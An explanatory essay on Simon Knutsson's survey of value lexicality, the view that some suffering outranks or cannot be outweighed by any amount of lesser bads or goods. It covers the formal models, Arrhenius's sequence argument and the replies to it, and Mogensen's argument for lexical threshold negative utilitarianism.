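# Simon Knutsson's "Value lexicality" and setting priorities when some suffering cannot be outweighed

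## What the essay says and how to state a lexical view

In moral philosophy, value lexicality between two good or bad things means that some amount of one outranks any amount of the other. For example, someone who sees lexicality between torture and mild headaches agrees with almost everyone that a thousand headaches are worse than two, but denies that any number of them, even a trillion, would be worse than the torture. The term alludes to dictionaries, which order words by their first letter and use later letters only to order words that start alike.

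The idea matters to anyone choosing which problems to work on first. People usually compare problems by size, meaning how many individuals they affect, how badly, and for how long. If some suffering outranks any amount of lesser trouble, or if no amount of happiness can make up for it, size alone will not settle the comparison.

"Value lexicality", dated 22 November 2016, is an introduction to the subject by the Stockholm philosopher Simon Knutsson. Knutsson (2016) complains that people often describe these ideas simplistically, with little appreciation of how much careful work philosophers have done on them. The essay mostly surveys that work but includes short statements of Knutsson's own opinion.

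### The essay and its author

Knutsson came to academic philosophy from charity evaluation. He volunteered at the charity evaluator GiveWell and became a research analyst there in 2010, later chaired the board of Animal Charity Evaluators, and then worked as a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) before becoming a doctoral student (Knutsson 2019). A Stockholm University page lists value theory and population ethics among his main interests and names Gustaf Arrhenius as one of his two supervisors. Knutsson finds lexicality plausible, while Arrhenius is one of its main critics. The objection that the essay sets out in most detail is Arrhenius's sequence argument, which links a terrible bad to a trivial one by small steps. According to Knutsson's personal site, he worked part-time for the Center for Reducing Suffering, an organisation that publishes on the ethics of suffering,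 during the last stage of his doctorate.

FRI was a research group concerned with future suffering. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, it began in July 2013, when the essayist Brian Tomasik ran a Facebook poll to choose its name. Two of its researchers, Sotala and Gloor (2017), gave its address as Berlin in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. It later moved to London and became the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020), which explained in March of that year that the old name had seemed "confusing and grandiose" for such a small group, and that its work now centred on s-risks, risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale. Knutsson asked FRI to take him off its website in July 2019 and no longer has any affiliation with it.

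The essay is on Knutsson's own website, where he lists it among his writings from 2016 with no journal or other publisher. The text mentions no institute. It is safest to read it as one philosopher's survey, not as an FRI position. FRI, now the Center on Long-Term Risk, had published its own position three months earlier in *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016).

"Value lexicality" contains only one remark relevant to setting priorities. Knutsson thinks it is important that there may be bads that no good can compensate for, partly because "it is a way to end up with a suffering-focused ethic". He does not recommend a cause or discuss s-risks.

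Suffering-focused ethics is a loose family of moral views. Knutsson and Vinding, in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics* (2024), describe them as views that give foremost priority to reducing suffering, usually severe suffering rather than everyday discomfort. They treat membership as a matter of degree. A person can hold such a view and still count happiness as good, or recognise duties and rights unrelated to suffering. Lexicality is one of several grounds for holding such a view. The Center on Long-Term Risk offers four intuitions, and only the claim that nothing can counterbalance torture-level suffering is lexical on its face. The other three are that making existing people happy matters more than creating happy people, that happiness consists in the absence of suffering, and that values other than reducing suffering have diminishing returns.

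A lexical claim ranks outcomes, or the things in them, as better or worse. It doesn't tell a person how to act without further moral premises. Knutsson and Vinding make a parallel point about the more radical thesis that nothing is good at all. Someone could accept that thesis and also think it wrong to destroy anything.

### What the view compares

Anyone stating a lexical view first has to say what kinds of things it compares. Knutsson distinguishes three cases.

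The oldest form of lexicality in the literature is between goods. W. D. Ross held in 1930 that virtue is better than any amount of pleasure, and Knutsson traces the general idea back at least to Francis Hutcheson in the eighteenth century. More recent defenders, such as Derek Parfit, tend to leave out virtue and claim instead that some number of rich lives, with knowledge, freedom and purpose as well as pleasure, is better than any number of lives that contain only minor simple pleasures.

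Lexicality between bads means that enough of one bad is worse than any amount of another. Philosophers have defended it with torture, premature death or pain as the worse bad, and mild headaches, annoyance or discomfort as the lesser one. Knutsson finds this kind of lexicality plausible, especially between the most terrible torture and mild discomfort.

Lexicality of bads over goods is the view that no amount of certain goods can counterbalance certain bads, where counterbalancing a bad means adding enough good that the whole is not bad. The view is meant to hold even for extreme numbers. In Knutsson's illustration, the happiness of trillions of individuals who exist over millions of years does not make up for the torture. He finds this kind of lexicality plausible too. He reports what others have held about lexicality between goods but gives no verdict.

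One could also hold the reverse view, that some good is so great that any outcome containing it is good, no matter how much of some bad the outcome also contains. Knutsson has not seen a philosopher endorse this view. The closest example he knows of is John Hick's remark that, in Christian theodicy, the Kingdom of God is so good that it outweighs all finite evils.

Lexicality between bads does not imply lexicality of bads over goods. A person may believe that no number of headaches is as bad as one instance of torture, and also that a long, blissful life can make up for that torture. That person should prioritize preventing torture over preventing headaches, but these beliefs alone give them no reason to prioritize preventing torture over creating bliss. Knutsson's remark about arriving at a suffering-focused ethic concerns lexicality of bads over goods, which addresses whether happiness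 can compensate for suffering.

A second mistake is to describe suffering by its cause. In *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, the Center for Reducing Suffering considers the claim that a day of burning at 500 degrees Celsius is worse than any amount of being uncomfortably hot at 50 degrees. This wording leaves it unclear whether the claim is about experiences or temperatures. Temperature is only a cause of suffering, and it varies smoothly whether or not the experience does. A lexical view about suffering should therefore describe the experience, for instance as one the sufferer finds unbearable, rather than the temperature.

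### Strong and weak lexicality

Suppose the comparison is between torture and mild discomfort. There are still two quite different things to claim about it.

Strong lexicality is the view that any amount of the worse bad, however small, is worse than any amount of the other. Weak lexicality is the view that some amount of the worse bad is worse than any amount of the other. That amount could be very large, for example all the horrors now occurring in every war zone and torture chamber in the world, as Knutsson notes. He takes both definitions, with minor changes, from Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz. Strong lexicality implies weak lexicality, but not the reverse.

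The same distinction applies to bads and goods. Weak lexicality of bads over goods means that some amount of the bad makes the whole bad, however much of the good is combined with it. Strong lexicality means that every amount of the bad does this.

The difference between strong and weak lexicality matters a lot for setting priorities. Under strong lexicality, any amount of the worse bad outranks any amount of the lesser one, so a moment of the first outranks a lifetime of the second for everybody on Earth. If "torture" includes a brief and fairly mild episode, this claim looks hard to believe. Limiting the term to the most extreme agony makes the claim easier to accept, but also makes it apply less often. Weak lexicality is easier to believe but may not settle the cases where people want advice. Someone who thinks that only the sum of the world's torture outranks every quantity of headaches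 can consistently hold that one torture is less bad than ten million headaches. The lexical part of that view therefore doesn't help with choosing between preventing one torture and preventing a very large number of headaches. Anyone who uses weak lexicality in practice has to say roughly where the threshold lies.

Knutsson does not commit himself to strong or weak lexicality. He also describes a still weaker form, minimal lexicality, on which there is some amount of the worse bad such that no amount of the other is worse than it. If every two amounts can be ranked, this is the same as weak lexicality. It is a separate position for people who think that some pairs of bads cannot be ranked, meaning that neither is at least as bad as the other.

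### Restricted and unrestricted lexicality

Anyone who claims that some suffering cannot be compensated for also has to specify which goods cannot compensate for it. On the restricted version, some bads are lexically worse than some goods, but not all goods. For example, perhaps no amount of happiness can counterbalance extreme suffering, but some other good, such as knowledge or justice, can. On the unrestricted version, no good of any kind can counterbalance these bads.

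Most writers in Knutsson's survey wrote about happiness specifically, which makes some of them hard to place. Jamie Mayerfeld held in 1999 that the lifelong bliss of others cannot counterbalance the lifelong torture of one person, no matter how many enjoy the bliss. That commits him to at least the restricted version. The passage compares only suffering with bliss, so Knutsson says he does not know whether Mayerfeld would accept that a different good could counterbalance the torture. Bengt Brülde belongs with Mayerfeld but is more cautious. He wrote in 2010 that there may well be sufferings that happiness cannot counterbalance. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, in 1955, and David Pearce, in 1995, endorsed the unrestricted version, and Schopenhauer seems to have held it as well. Knutsson himself calls the unrestricted version "still plausible", which is milder than an endorsement.

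The two versions are equivalent for someone who thinks happiness is the only good. They differ for someone who also values art, knowledge or the survival of humanity for its own sake. The restricted version leaves open that a future with terrible suffering could be good on the whole, while the unrestricted version rules this out once the suffering is bad enough or there is enough of it. In later writings, Knutsson goes further and doubts that anything has positive value for its own sake. In the 2016 essay, he argues on the assumption that there are goods and asks what they can outweigh.

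### Lexicality and arithmetic

A lexical view can look incompatible with arithmetic, because if each bad has a fixed, finite negative value and the values simply add up, enough small bads will always be worse than one large bad. For example, if a headache has the value −1 and a torture has the value −1,000, then 1,001 headaches are worse than the torture. Changing the torture's value to −1,000,000 only raises the number of headaches needed.

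Knutsson describes two ways around this. One is to replace the single number with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The first entry counts instances of the worse bad, say torture, and the second counts instances of the lesser bad, say discomfort. Two tortures and four discomforts give (−2, −4), while one torture and five discomforts give (−1, −5). (−2, −4) is worse because its first entry is lower, even though the entries in each vector add up to −6. The second entries matter only when the first are equal, so (−1, −5) is worse than (−1, −4).

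Vectors of this kind can be added, so the two outcomes together total (−3, −9), or three tortures and nine discomforts. The vectors represent strong lexicality, because even if the second outcome were (−1, −1,000,000,000), it would still be less bad than (−2, −4). They can also represent lexicality between bads and goods if the second entry counts pleasures, since (−1, 1,000,000,000) then ranks below an empty outcome of (0, 0).

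The other approach keeps ordinary numbers but lets the value of each additional unit shrink. As the amount of a good or bad grows, its total value approaches a limit, say 100, without passing it. Knutsson credits this suggestion to Erik Carlson and Rabinowicz. Suppose each torture counts −60, with no shrinking. The first pleasure counts 10, and each one after it closes a tenth of the remaining distance to 100, so the second adds 9, the third 8.1, and so on. Eight pleasures are worth about 57 in total and nine about 61, so nine are enough to counterbalance one torture. But no number of pleasures can counterbalance two tortures, which count −120. Fifty pleasures are worth about 99.5, and adding more never brings their total to 100, so the combined value of the pleasures and the two tortures stays below −20.

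Pleasure can outweigh one torture but not two, which makes this weak lexicality of bads over goods. This happens because the total value of the goods is limited, even though nothing in the example is infinitely bad and the second torture is no worse than the first. The threshold depends on the numbers: at −30 per torture, it takes four before pleasure can no longer outweigh them, and at −101 one is enough.

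People who have never heard of lexicality may hold something close to this view. The Center on Long-Term Risk observes that many would refuse to multiply a perfectly happy population a billionfold if that lowered the quality of each life, as if extra happiness counted for less and less. Yet most would say that one more being in extreme suffering is equally bad however many there already are. Together, these attitudes have the shape of the example above. The problem is that a pleasure worth 10 in an empty world is worth almost nothing in a crowded one, though it feels the same to whoever has it. The Center partly concedes this when it says that diminishing returns are hard to build into a theory without seeming arbitrary.

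Some philosophers would not call the shrinking-value case lexicality. Knutsson expects Rabinowicz, for example, to object that it is "value superiority", a broader notion that includes lexicality as one kind. Knutsson uses the two terms as synonyms because "lexicality" is better known.

Knutsson offers both models for people who believe in adding up value. He doubts, with or without lexicality, that values can be "added and subtracted into sums", at least across individuals. This doubt doesn't undermine the definitions, because they involve only amounts of a bad and comparisons of what is worse. Someone who shares it can still judge that the torture of one individual is worse than the mild discomfort of any number of others, without assigning a total to either side. But they can't calculate where a weak threshold falls, as one could with the −60 and the 100. They have to find it by judging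 cases directly, comparing a very large happy population with two tortures, then twenty, then two thousand.

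## Testing a lexical view with the sequence argument

Direct judgments about cases can also count against a lexical view. Many people who think torture is worse than any number of mild headaches would hesitate to say it is worse than any amount of something almost as bad. Proponents of sequence arguments build on that hesitation by asking where lexicality begins. Larry Temkin, Alastair Norcross and Stuart Rachels published early versions between 1996 and 1998. The 2016 essay presents a later version, which Arrhenius stated for goods in 2005 and Knutsson rewords for bads. In *Value superiority*, a proposal for doctoral research, Knutsson (2017) called it the best sequence argument against lexicality.

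### From torture to a mild headache

Knutsson (2021) illustrates the sequence in *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory* with torture, a terrible disease, a less serious disease, severe headache, moderate headache and mild headache. A full sequence has many more items, so that each is only slightly milder than the one before.

Suppose that torture is weakly lexically worse than mild headache. The argument needs two assumptions, completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that of any two amounts, at least one is at least as bad as the other. Transitivity means that if A is at least as bad as B, and B is at least as bad as C, then A is at least as bad as C.

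1. Go down the list and stop at the first bad that torture is weakly lexically worse than. There must be one, since mild headache qualifies if nothing earlier does. Say it is moderate headache.
2. Some amount of torture, say a year, is then worse than any amount of moderate headache.
3. Severe headache comes earlier on the list, so torture is not weakly lexically worse than severe headache. For any amount of torture, then, there is some amount of severe headache that the torture is not worse than. For the year of torture, say this is a billion years of severe headache.
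4. By completeness, the billion years of severe headache are at least as bad as the year of torture.
5. The year of torture is worse than any amount of moderate headache. By transitivity, so are the billion years of severe headache.

Severe headache is therefore weakly lexically worse than its neighbour, moderate headache. Stopping elsewhere on the list only changes which neighbours stand in this relation. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, prove the result for every finite sequence. Strong lexicality between the ends leads to the same result, because it implies weak lexicality.

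Arrhenius finds this consequence implausible. If one headache is barely milder than another, it seems that enough extra time with the milder one should make up for the difference in intensity. The lexical view implies that at some point in the list no amount of extra time is enough, even trillions of years. Arrhenius takes this as a reason to reject lexicality between the two ends of the list as well.

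### Accepting a break between neighbours

Rabinowicz, who proved the result with Arrhenius, is not worried by it, because he thinks one bad can be weakly lexically worse than another while being only slightly worse. The derivation gives this some support. It shows only that some number of severe headaches, possibly an enormous number, is worse than any number of moderate ones. It does not show that a single severe headache is.

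Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think the response is fairly easy to accept if a good life needs several different things, such as friendship and knowledge, but much harder to accept for pleasures that differ only slightly in intensity. Suffering ranked by intensity looks more like the pleasures, so this response is weakest for the kind of lexicality that matters most to a suffering-focused ethic.

Critics often make the stronger claim that at some step a single instance of one bad must be worse than any amount of the next. Vinding (2020), in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, uses another result by Arrhenius and Rabinowicz to show that this is false. Suppose that three seconds of torment are worse than any number of seconds of toe-stubbing, but one second of torment is not. In a sequence of one second of toe-stubbing, then one, two and three seconds of torment, enough of each item is worse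 than the next, yet no amount of toe-stubbing is worse than the three seconds of torment.

The same thing can happen with three different bads if the milder ones follow the shrinking-value model described earlier. In this example, higher numbers mean worse, and each b1 counts for 10. The total for *n* instances of b2 is 15 − 7/2^(*n*−1), and for *n* instances of b3 it is 9 − 9/2^*n*.

| Number of instances | b1 | b2 | b3 |
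|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 11.5 | 6.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 14.13 | 8.44 |
| Upper limit | none | 15 | 9 |

One b1 is worse than any number of b3s, whose total badness never reaches 9, so there is strong lexicality between the ends of the sequence. But two b2s are worse than one b1, and four b3s are worse than one b2, so neither pair of neighbours is strongly lexical.

The example also shows how an intuitive chain of trades can fail. Replacing one b1 with two b2s makes the outcome worse. Replacing each b2 with four b3s then makes it better than it was at the start, even though four b3s are worse than one b2. The eight b3s total 8.96, less than the original 10, because the second four add only about 0.5.

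Weak lexicality between neighbours remains, because two b1s count for 20, more than any number of b2s, and two b2s count for 11.5, more than any number of b3s. A single b2 is nearly as bad as a single b1, yet a million b2s are less bad than two b1s. Arrhenius originally objected to this implication.

Another difficulty comes from Weak Independence, the principle that replacing part of a whole with something at least as good always gives a whole that is at least as good. Cato (2026) proves in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority* that, given completeness and transitivity, this principle makes weak and strong lexicality equivalent. So even if we assume only weak lexicality between the ends of the sequence, there is again a strong break between neighbours. Karsten Klint Jensen had earlier derived the equivalence from a more demanding principle.

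Anyone who avoids strong breaks in this way must therefore hold that how bad some suffering is can depend on what other suffering there is. This is easiest to believe when all the suffering is in one mind. Vinding suggests, for example, that an intensely painful headache and intense despair might be unbearable together even though neither would be unbearable alone. It is harder to see why a stranger's headache should matter less because people on another continent also have headaches.

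### Amounts that cannot be ranked

Arrhenius's argument also fails without completeness, because the fourth step does not follow if a year of torture and a billion years of severe headache cannot be ranked. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that a weaker result still holds, in which some neighbouring pair is minimally lexical. For instance, no amount of moderate headache is worse than a certain amount of severe headache. This is easier to accept because some amounts of moderate headache may be unrankable against that amount of severe headache.

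But the gaps in the ranking have to be unusual. Thornley explains the problem in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, drawing on a proof by Toby Handfield and Rabinowicz. Suppose two job contracts offer the same pay, one for 40 hours a week and one for a minute less. The longer one is worse. A raise might make it hard to rank against the shorter one, and a large enough raise would make it better. In the lexical case, adding moderate headaches can take them from less bad to unrankable, but adding more never makes them worse. Thornley calls this radical incompleteness and considers it a new and controversial phenomenon. Rabinowicz has argued elsewhere that it is acceptable.

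In the 2017 proposal, Knutsson tried to answer the argument differently, by redefining lexicality to cover infinite amounts as well as finite ones. A year of torture might be worse than any finite amount of severe headache but not worse than an infinite amount. Torture is then not lexically worse than severe headache in the new sense, and step three no longer supplies the finite amount that the argument needs. Erik Carlson objected in conversation that a good principle should avoid implausible results for finite amounts too. His objection seems right, since weak lexicality in the original sense still holds between neighbours in the sequence.

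### Whether every step is small

The argument also assumes that one can get from torture to a mild headache by steps that each change the value only slightly. Carlson (2015), in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, says that this assumption "threatens to beg the question", because a believer in lexicality will deny it. In Carlson's own account, which concerns goods, a very good life needs most of the things on a list that includes friendship, knowledge and freedom. An impoverished life can't become very good just by gaining more of what it already contains. At some point it must gain a new kind of good, and that step is arguably not slight.

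The argument can be restated so that each step is a small factual change, however much value it involves. Knutsson suggests this on Arrhenius's behalf but doubts that it would save the argument. Thornley restates it using lives that differ by a single second of pain, and objects that a believer in lexicality who calls one such step a large loss of value has only hidden the difficulty. Carlson's charge is fair against the original wording, but the new wording still requires a defender of lexicality to explain why one tiny factual change matters so much.

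Knutsson summarises Justin Klocksiem's account of pain, on which a threshold of intensity separates discomfort, such as a mosquito bite, from genuine pain, such as a skinned knee or a broken bone. A long enough episode of genuine pain is worse than any amount of discomfort. The threshold is a recognisable place for a break in the sequence, but it is very low. It puts skinned knees on the same side as torture, so it gives no lexical reason to relieve torture before skinned knees.

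The Center for Reducing Suffering describes a higher threshold, at suffering so intense that the sufferer cannot consent to it. Its burning example becomes a sequence if the day at 500 degrees is followed by ten days at 490, a hundred at 480, and so on down to 10^45 days at 50. A person enduring 50 degrees for that long would eventually find it unbearable. The last item therefore includes more than mild discomfort, and someone can call it worse than the first day without giving up lexicality. This reply works against sequences built from temperatures and durations, but a critic can still build one from brief experiences, each slightly more bearable than the last.

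The Center replies that bearableness comes in degrees, so there doesn't have to be a sharp break. Mozaffar Qizilbash seems to argue similarly about illness, as Knutsson reads him. Serious illness may be lexically worse than non-serious illness, but both terms are vague, so no illness has to be lexically worse than a slightly milder one. In classical logic, where every statement is either true or false, the proof still shows that there is a break, though vagueness makes it less surprising that nobody can find it. Handfield and Rabinowicz find such a break counterintuitive even if its location is indeterminate, but Jacob Nebel and Teruji Thomas don't.

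### Degrees of truth

Knutsson therefore asks what happens without classical logic. In many-valued logic, a statement can be true to any degree from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). These degrees are not probabilities. As suffering gets milder, it could become gradually less true that it is lexically worse than a headache.

Transitivity then comes in several forms, and the sequence argument works with only some of them. Suppose "A is at least as bad as B" is true to degree 0.8 and "B is at least as bad as C" to degree 0.7. The table gives the lowest degree that each form allows for "A is at least as bad as C".

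| Form of transitivity | Lowest degree allowed | Does the sequence argument work? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.7, the lower of the two | Yes. Some neighbouring pair is lexical to at least the same degree as the ends |
| Product | 0.56, the two multiplied | Yes, if lexicality between the ends is completely true |
| Sensitive | Anything above 0 | Yes, if lexicality between the ends is completely true and there are finitely many degrees |
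| Sum minus one | 0.5 | Generally no |

Knutsson also grants the critic a version of completeness, on which the degree to which A is worse than B and the degree to which B is at least as bad as A add up to 1.

The paper includes a model of how lexicality might fade along a sequence of three bads, again called b1, b2 and b3. It is completely true that one b1 is worse than one b3. As the number of b3s grows, the degree of truth falls, but never below 0.55. With nine b1s, this lower limit is 0.67, and it approaches 0.7 as the number of b1s increases. So it is true to degree 0.7 that b1 is weakly lexically worse than b3. The corresponding claims about b1 and b2, and about b2 and b3, are true only to degree 0.5. Knutsson finds that the model satisfies the sum-minus-one form.

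The model shows that no neighbouring pair in the sequence has to be as lexical as the pair at its ends. But a defender who uses it can only say that torture is lexically worse than a mild headache to degree 0.7, which is a weaker claim than most defenders intend. A critic may also think that 0.5 is too high a degree of lexicality for two bads that hardly differ.

Knutsson thinks the critic's most promising premise is restricted product transitivity, the product form limited to three different kinds of bad. The unrestricted form has an awkward consequence. Suppose b1 and b2 are so different that it is true to degree 0.25 that 100 b1s are at least as bad as 100 b2s, and true to the same degree that 100 b2s are at least as bad as 101 b1s. The unrestricted form then implies that it is true to at least degree 0.0625 that 100 b1s are at least as bad as 101 b1s, when the degree should be 0. The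 restriction excludes this case because it involves only two kinds of bad.

Even with the restriction, the minimum form has another problem. If two comparisons are each close to false, the comparison that combines them could reasonably be even closer to false, which the product form allows but the minimum form rules out. Restricted product transitivity is therefore hard to fault, and it still makes the argument valid when lexicality between the ends of the sequence is completely true. A defender could object that the restriction is ad hoc.

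Assigning a degree of truth just below 1 helps only a little. With three bads, if the comparison between the first and last is true to degree 0.99, restricted product transitivity requires a degree of at least 0.9 for one of the neighbouring pairs. Over ten steps, the required minimum is only about 0.37. Knutsson leaves open how low the degrees could go in a long and realistic sequence.

### Whether rival views do better

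The main alternative to a lexical view is an Archimedean one, on which enough of a lesser good or bad can always outweigh a greater one. Thornley argues that Archimedean views have a similar problem. Thornley's paper, published online in *Economics and Philosophy* in September 2021, compares populations and assumes separability, the principle that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which outcome is better.

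If separability holds, weak breaks imply strong ones, much as in Cato's proof. A lexical view then implies either that one good life is better than any number of slightly worse lives, or that the ranking is radically incomplete. The same holds in reverse for bad lives.

An Archimedean also believes that any number of good lives is better than any number of bad ones. If we add pain one second at a time to a turbulent life whose joys just outweigh its miseries, the life eventually becomes bad. If all populations can be ranked, then at some point one life must be better than any number of lives each with one more second of pain. If not all populations can be ranked, the Archimedean faces radical incompleteness too, meaning that for any wonderful population and any terrible one, some third population is neither worse than the wonderful one nor better than the terrible one.

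The Archimedean can answer that this break comes exactly where lives stop being good, which is where we would expect one. Thornley replies that the two lives still differ by only a second of pain. Even so, the Archimedean's answer has some force, because the line between good and bad lives matters on almost any view, while a lexical threshold needs a separate defence.

Thornley's parallel also depends on a sequence that crosses from good to bad. Every item between torture and a mild headache is bad, and an Archimedean needs no break in that sequence. The Archimedean must therefore accept that enough mild headaches are worse than the torture. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that many people may find this harder to believe than anything the lexical view implies. It also questions the assumption that all suffering can be placed on one numerical scale that is valid across people.

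### Intuitions about huge numbers

Much then depends on the intuition that no number of headaches could be worse than torture. Norcross, John Broome and Alex Voorhoeve argue that such intuitions are unreliable because people cannot grasp numbers like a trillion. Someone who tries to imagine a trillion headaches may be imagining only a few thousand.

Knutsson quotes Derek Parfit's reply that people can understand the claim that no number would be enough even if they can't imagine very large numbers. Parfit is right about understanding, since mathematicians make claims about all numbers without picturing them. But his reply doesn't show that the claim is correct, and the critics question why people believe it.

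Vinding (2022), in *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality*, examines studies of scope neglect, the tendency to ignore how many individuals a problem affects. In these studies, people offer about as much money to help many victims as to help a few with the same problem. The studies do not test how people compare very different bads, such as torture and discomfort. Vinding adds that someone might think extreme suffering worse than any amount of ugly art, and that it would be odd to blame this view on a failure to imagine enough ugly art.

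Vinding also argues that people misjudge intensity, perhaps more than they misjudge numbers. The journalist Jacobo Timerman, a torture survivor, described "a pain without points of reference". Someone who has never felt anything like it probably underestimates how bad it is. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks people are biased in only one direction, but it does not establish lexicality. If people underestimate torture a thousandfold, they should count it as a thousand times worse, and enough headaches could still outweigh it.

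Finally, Vinding suggests that unease about huge numbers may come from real-life uncertainty about how bad experiences are. If one in a billion apparently mild experiences is really extreme suffering, then ten billion of them contain ten cases on average. Even someone who accepts strong lexicality could then think it worse to create the ten billion than one experience that appears extreme. A thought experiment about headaches stipulates that none of them is extreme suffering, but readers may still intuitively allow for that possibility.

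## Deciding whether happiness can outweigh extreme suffering

Lexicality between bads leaves open whether happiness can make up for torture, so lexicality of bads over goods needs arguments of its own.

### Intuitions about a single victim

Many people start from cases like Mayerfeld's, in which one person suffers lifelong torture while any number of others enjoy lifelong bliss. Mayerfeld draws on a thought experiment by William James, which also inspired Ursula Le Guin's short story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas". In the story, a city's joy depends on keeping one child locked up in filth and misery. All the citizens eventually learn this, and most accept it, but a few leave for good. Readers who sympathise with those who leave may conclude that no amount of happiness could make up for the child's suffering.

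Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, explains the sympathy differently. Leaving does nothing for the child, so it makes more sense as a refusal to be complicit in a wrong. Someone can think it wrong to use an innocent child in this way without having any view about how much happiness would outweigh her suffering.

Mayerfeld says that he still has his intuition even when the suffering is not a means to anyone's happiness, but Mogensen loses his. Mogensen imagines that the child lives in a far-off country and has no connection with Omelas, except that rescuing her would destroy the city's happiness. In that case, he no longer feels that the happiness is too little to justify leaving her there.

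The Center for Reducing Suffering, in *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, finds this test unfair. The child's misery is horrific but far from the worst possible, so a defender could set the threshold at much more severe suffering. People may also resist destroying the happy city in the revised case because they favour the status quo or think destruction is bad in itself. The Center would rather start from an empty world and ask whether to create the victim and the happy people together. That test is cleaner, but it is less obvious what most people would say.

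Another thought experiment involves only one person. You will live through every life in the world, one after another, you care only about your own pleasure and pain, and you know exactly how each life will feel. For a utilitarian who counts only pleasure and pain, the best world is the one you would choose to live through. Would any amount of bliss afterwards make you accept seventy years of the worst possible torture? A utilitarian who would refuse has some reason to think that happiness cannot outweigh such suffering.

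Welfare can be added up even if no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering, since it could be represented by vectors, which can be added just as single numbers can. Critics sometimes cite John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that single numbers can represent rational preferences, but the theorem assumes continuity, which means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is as good as B. Someone who would not accept any risk of torture for any amount of bliss rejects that assumption.

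But people who refuse the offer will probably refuse it just as confidently for ten billion years of bliss as for 10^100 years, so their refusal doesn't show whether the torture is impossible to outweigh or just extremely hard to outweigh. There is a second problem. Suppose enough happiness can outweigh any amount of slightly milder suffering, but no amount can outweigh an hour of the torture. If these judgments hold whatever else the world contains, the hour is worse than any amount of the milder suffering. It would then be better to shorten the torture by an hour even if that turned a trillion happy lives into lives of the milder suffering. Many people who refuse the original offer would refuse this one as well, so their intuitions conflict, much as they do in the sequence argument.

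Some people in extreme suffering judge that nothing could outweigh it and would not agree to continue for any reward. Knutsson (2023) writes in *My moral view* that we should side with them, partly out of respect for their refusal. That respect is a moral reason to accept their judgment, in addition to any evidence their judgment provides about how bad the experience is. But a person may judge differently once the suffering has stopped, and it is not clear why the earlier judgment should count for more.

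### Mogensen's argument

Mogensen published *The weight of suffering* in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2024, having first written it as a working paper at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford. He derives an answer to whether bliss can outweigh torture from comparisons that many people find easier, rather than asking readers to judge the question directly.

The conclusion is lexical threshold negative utilitarianism, the view that there is a kind of life so terrible that adding even one such life makes any population worse, however many good lives are added with it. The name is misleading, because the view only ranks populations and a person can accept it without being a utilitarian.

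Mogensen's first premise is that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are barely not worth living. That number might be the ten billion long lives of pure agony that Tim Mulgan imagined. Mogensen's second premise is that however many excellent lives we add to a population, we make it worse if we also add enough lives that are barely not worth living.

The first premise is already a lexical claim, but only of weak lexicality between bads. The second premise connects it to happiness. Mogensen also assumes completeness, transitivity and separability. Separability here means that adding the same people to both sides of a comparison does not change the ranking.

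The first stage of the proof shows that a single tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad ones.

1. Suppose, to the contrary, that one tortured life is not worse than some number of barely bad lives, say a thousand. By completeness, it is at least as good as they are.
2. Add a tortured life to both sides. By separability, two tortured lives are at least as good as one tortured life and a thousand barely bad ones.
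3. Go back to the first comparison and add a thousand barely bad lives to both sides. One tortured life and a thousand barely bad ones are at least as good as two thousand barely bad ones.
4. By transitivity, two tortured lives are at least as good as two thousand barely bad ones.
5. Continue in this way until ten billion tortured lives are at least as good as ten trillion barely bad ones. This contradicts the first premise.

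Weak lexicality has become strong lexicality, much as in Cato's proof.

The second stage brings in happiness. Take any population and add as many blissful lives as you like. The second premise implies that adding some number of barely bad lives, say a trillion, would make this larger population worse than the original. One tortured life is worse than that trillion. By separability, replacing the trillion with the one tortured life makes the larger population worse still. By transitivity, the original population is better than the same population with the blissful lives and one tortured life added.

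Mogensen does not claim that we should accept this conclusion. He wants to know what we must give up to avoid it.

### The cost of rejecting a premise

Mogensen cannot take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity, and he finds separability nearly as compelling. In the shrinking-value model described earlier, which lacks separability, nine pleasures make up for one torture, but if the world already contains fifty pleasures, adding the nine pleasures and the torture lowers its value by almost 60. Whether the addition is an improvement therefore depends on how much pleasure there is elsewhere, even in places or times that nobody can affect. Derek Parfit objected to such theories on the grounds that research in Egyptology can't be relevant to whether we should have children.

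Completeness is easier to give up, and Mogensen thinks it may well be false. But only the first stage of the proof needs it. The rest still shows that some larger number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, cannot be outweighed. Giving up completeness may not help much if the future is very large. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10^28 future people, of whom ten billion would be one in a billion billion.

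Someone who rejects the first premise can accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, which says that a large enough number of lives barely not worth living is worse than ten billion lives of agony. Mulgan finds this repugnant, but Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson say they cannot see why. Critics of lexicality already accept a similar claim about headaches and torture. Mogensen suggests that his own argument may also be a reason to accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion.

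A middle position is that large numbers of barely bad lives cannot be ranked against the tortured ones. Mogensen shows that this does not avoid the problem, because if the second premise still holds, the sudden end of all sentient life would not be worse than a future with enough tortured lives, no matter how many blissful lives that future also contained.

The remaining option is to reject the second premise, which means accepting that some lives are so good that adding them can justify adding any number of barely bad ones. Lexical total utilitarianism implies this. It gives each life a vector like those described earlier, with a first entry for what is deeply important, such as autonomy or meaning, and a second for minor pleasures and discomforts. If a superb life is (1, 0) and a barely bad one is (0, −1), then one superb life and a billion barely bad ones add up to (1, −1,000,000,000),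 which still ranks above (0, 0).

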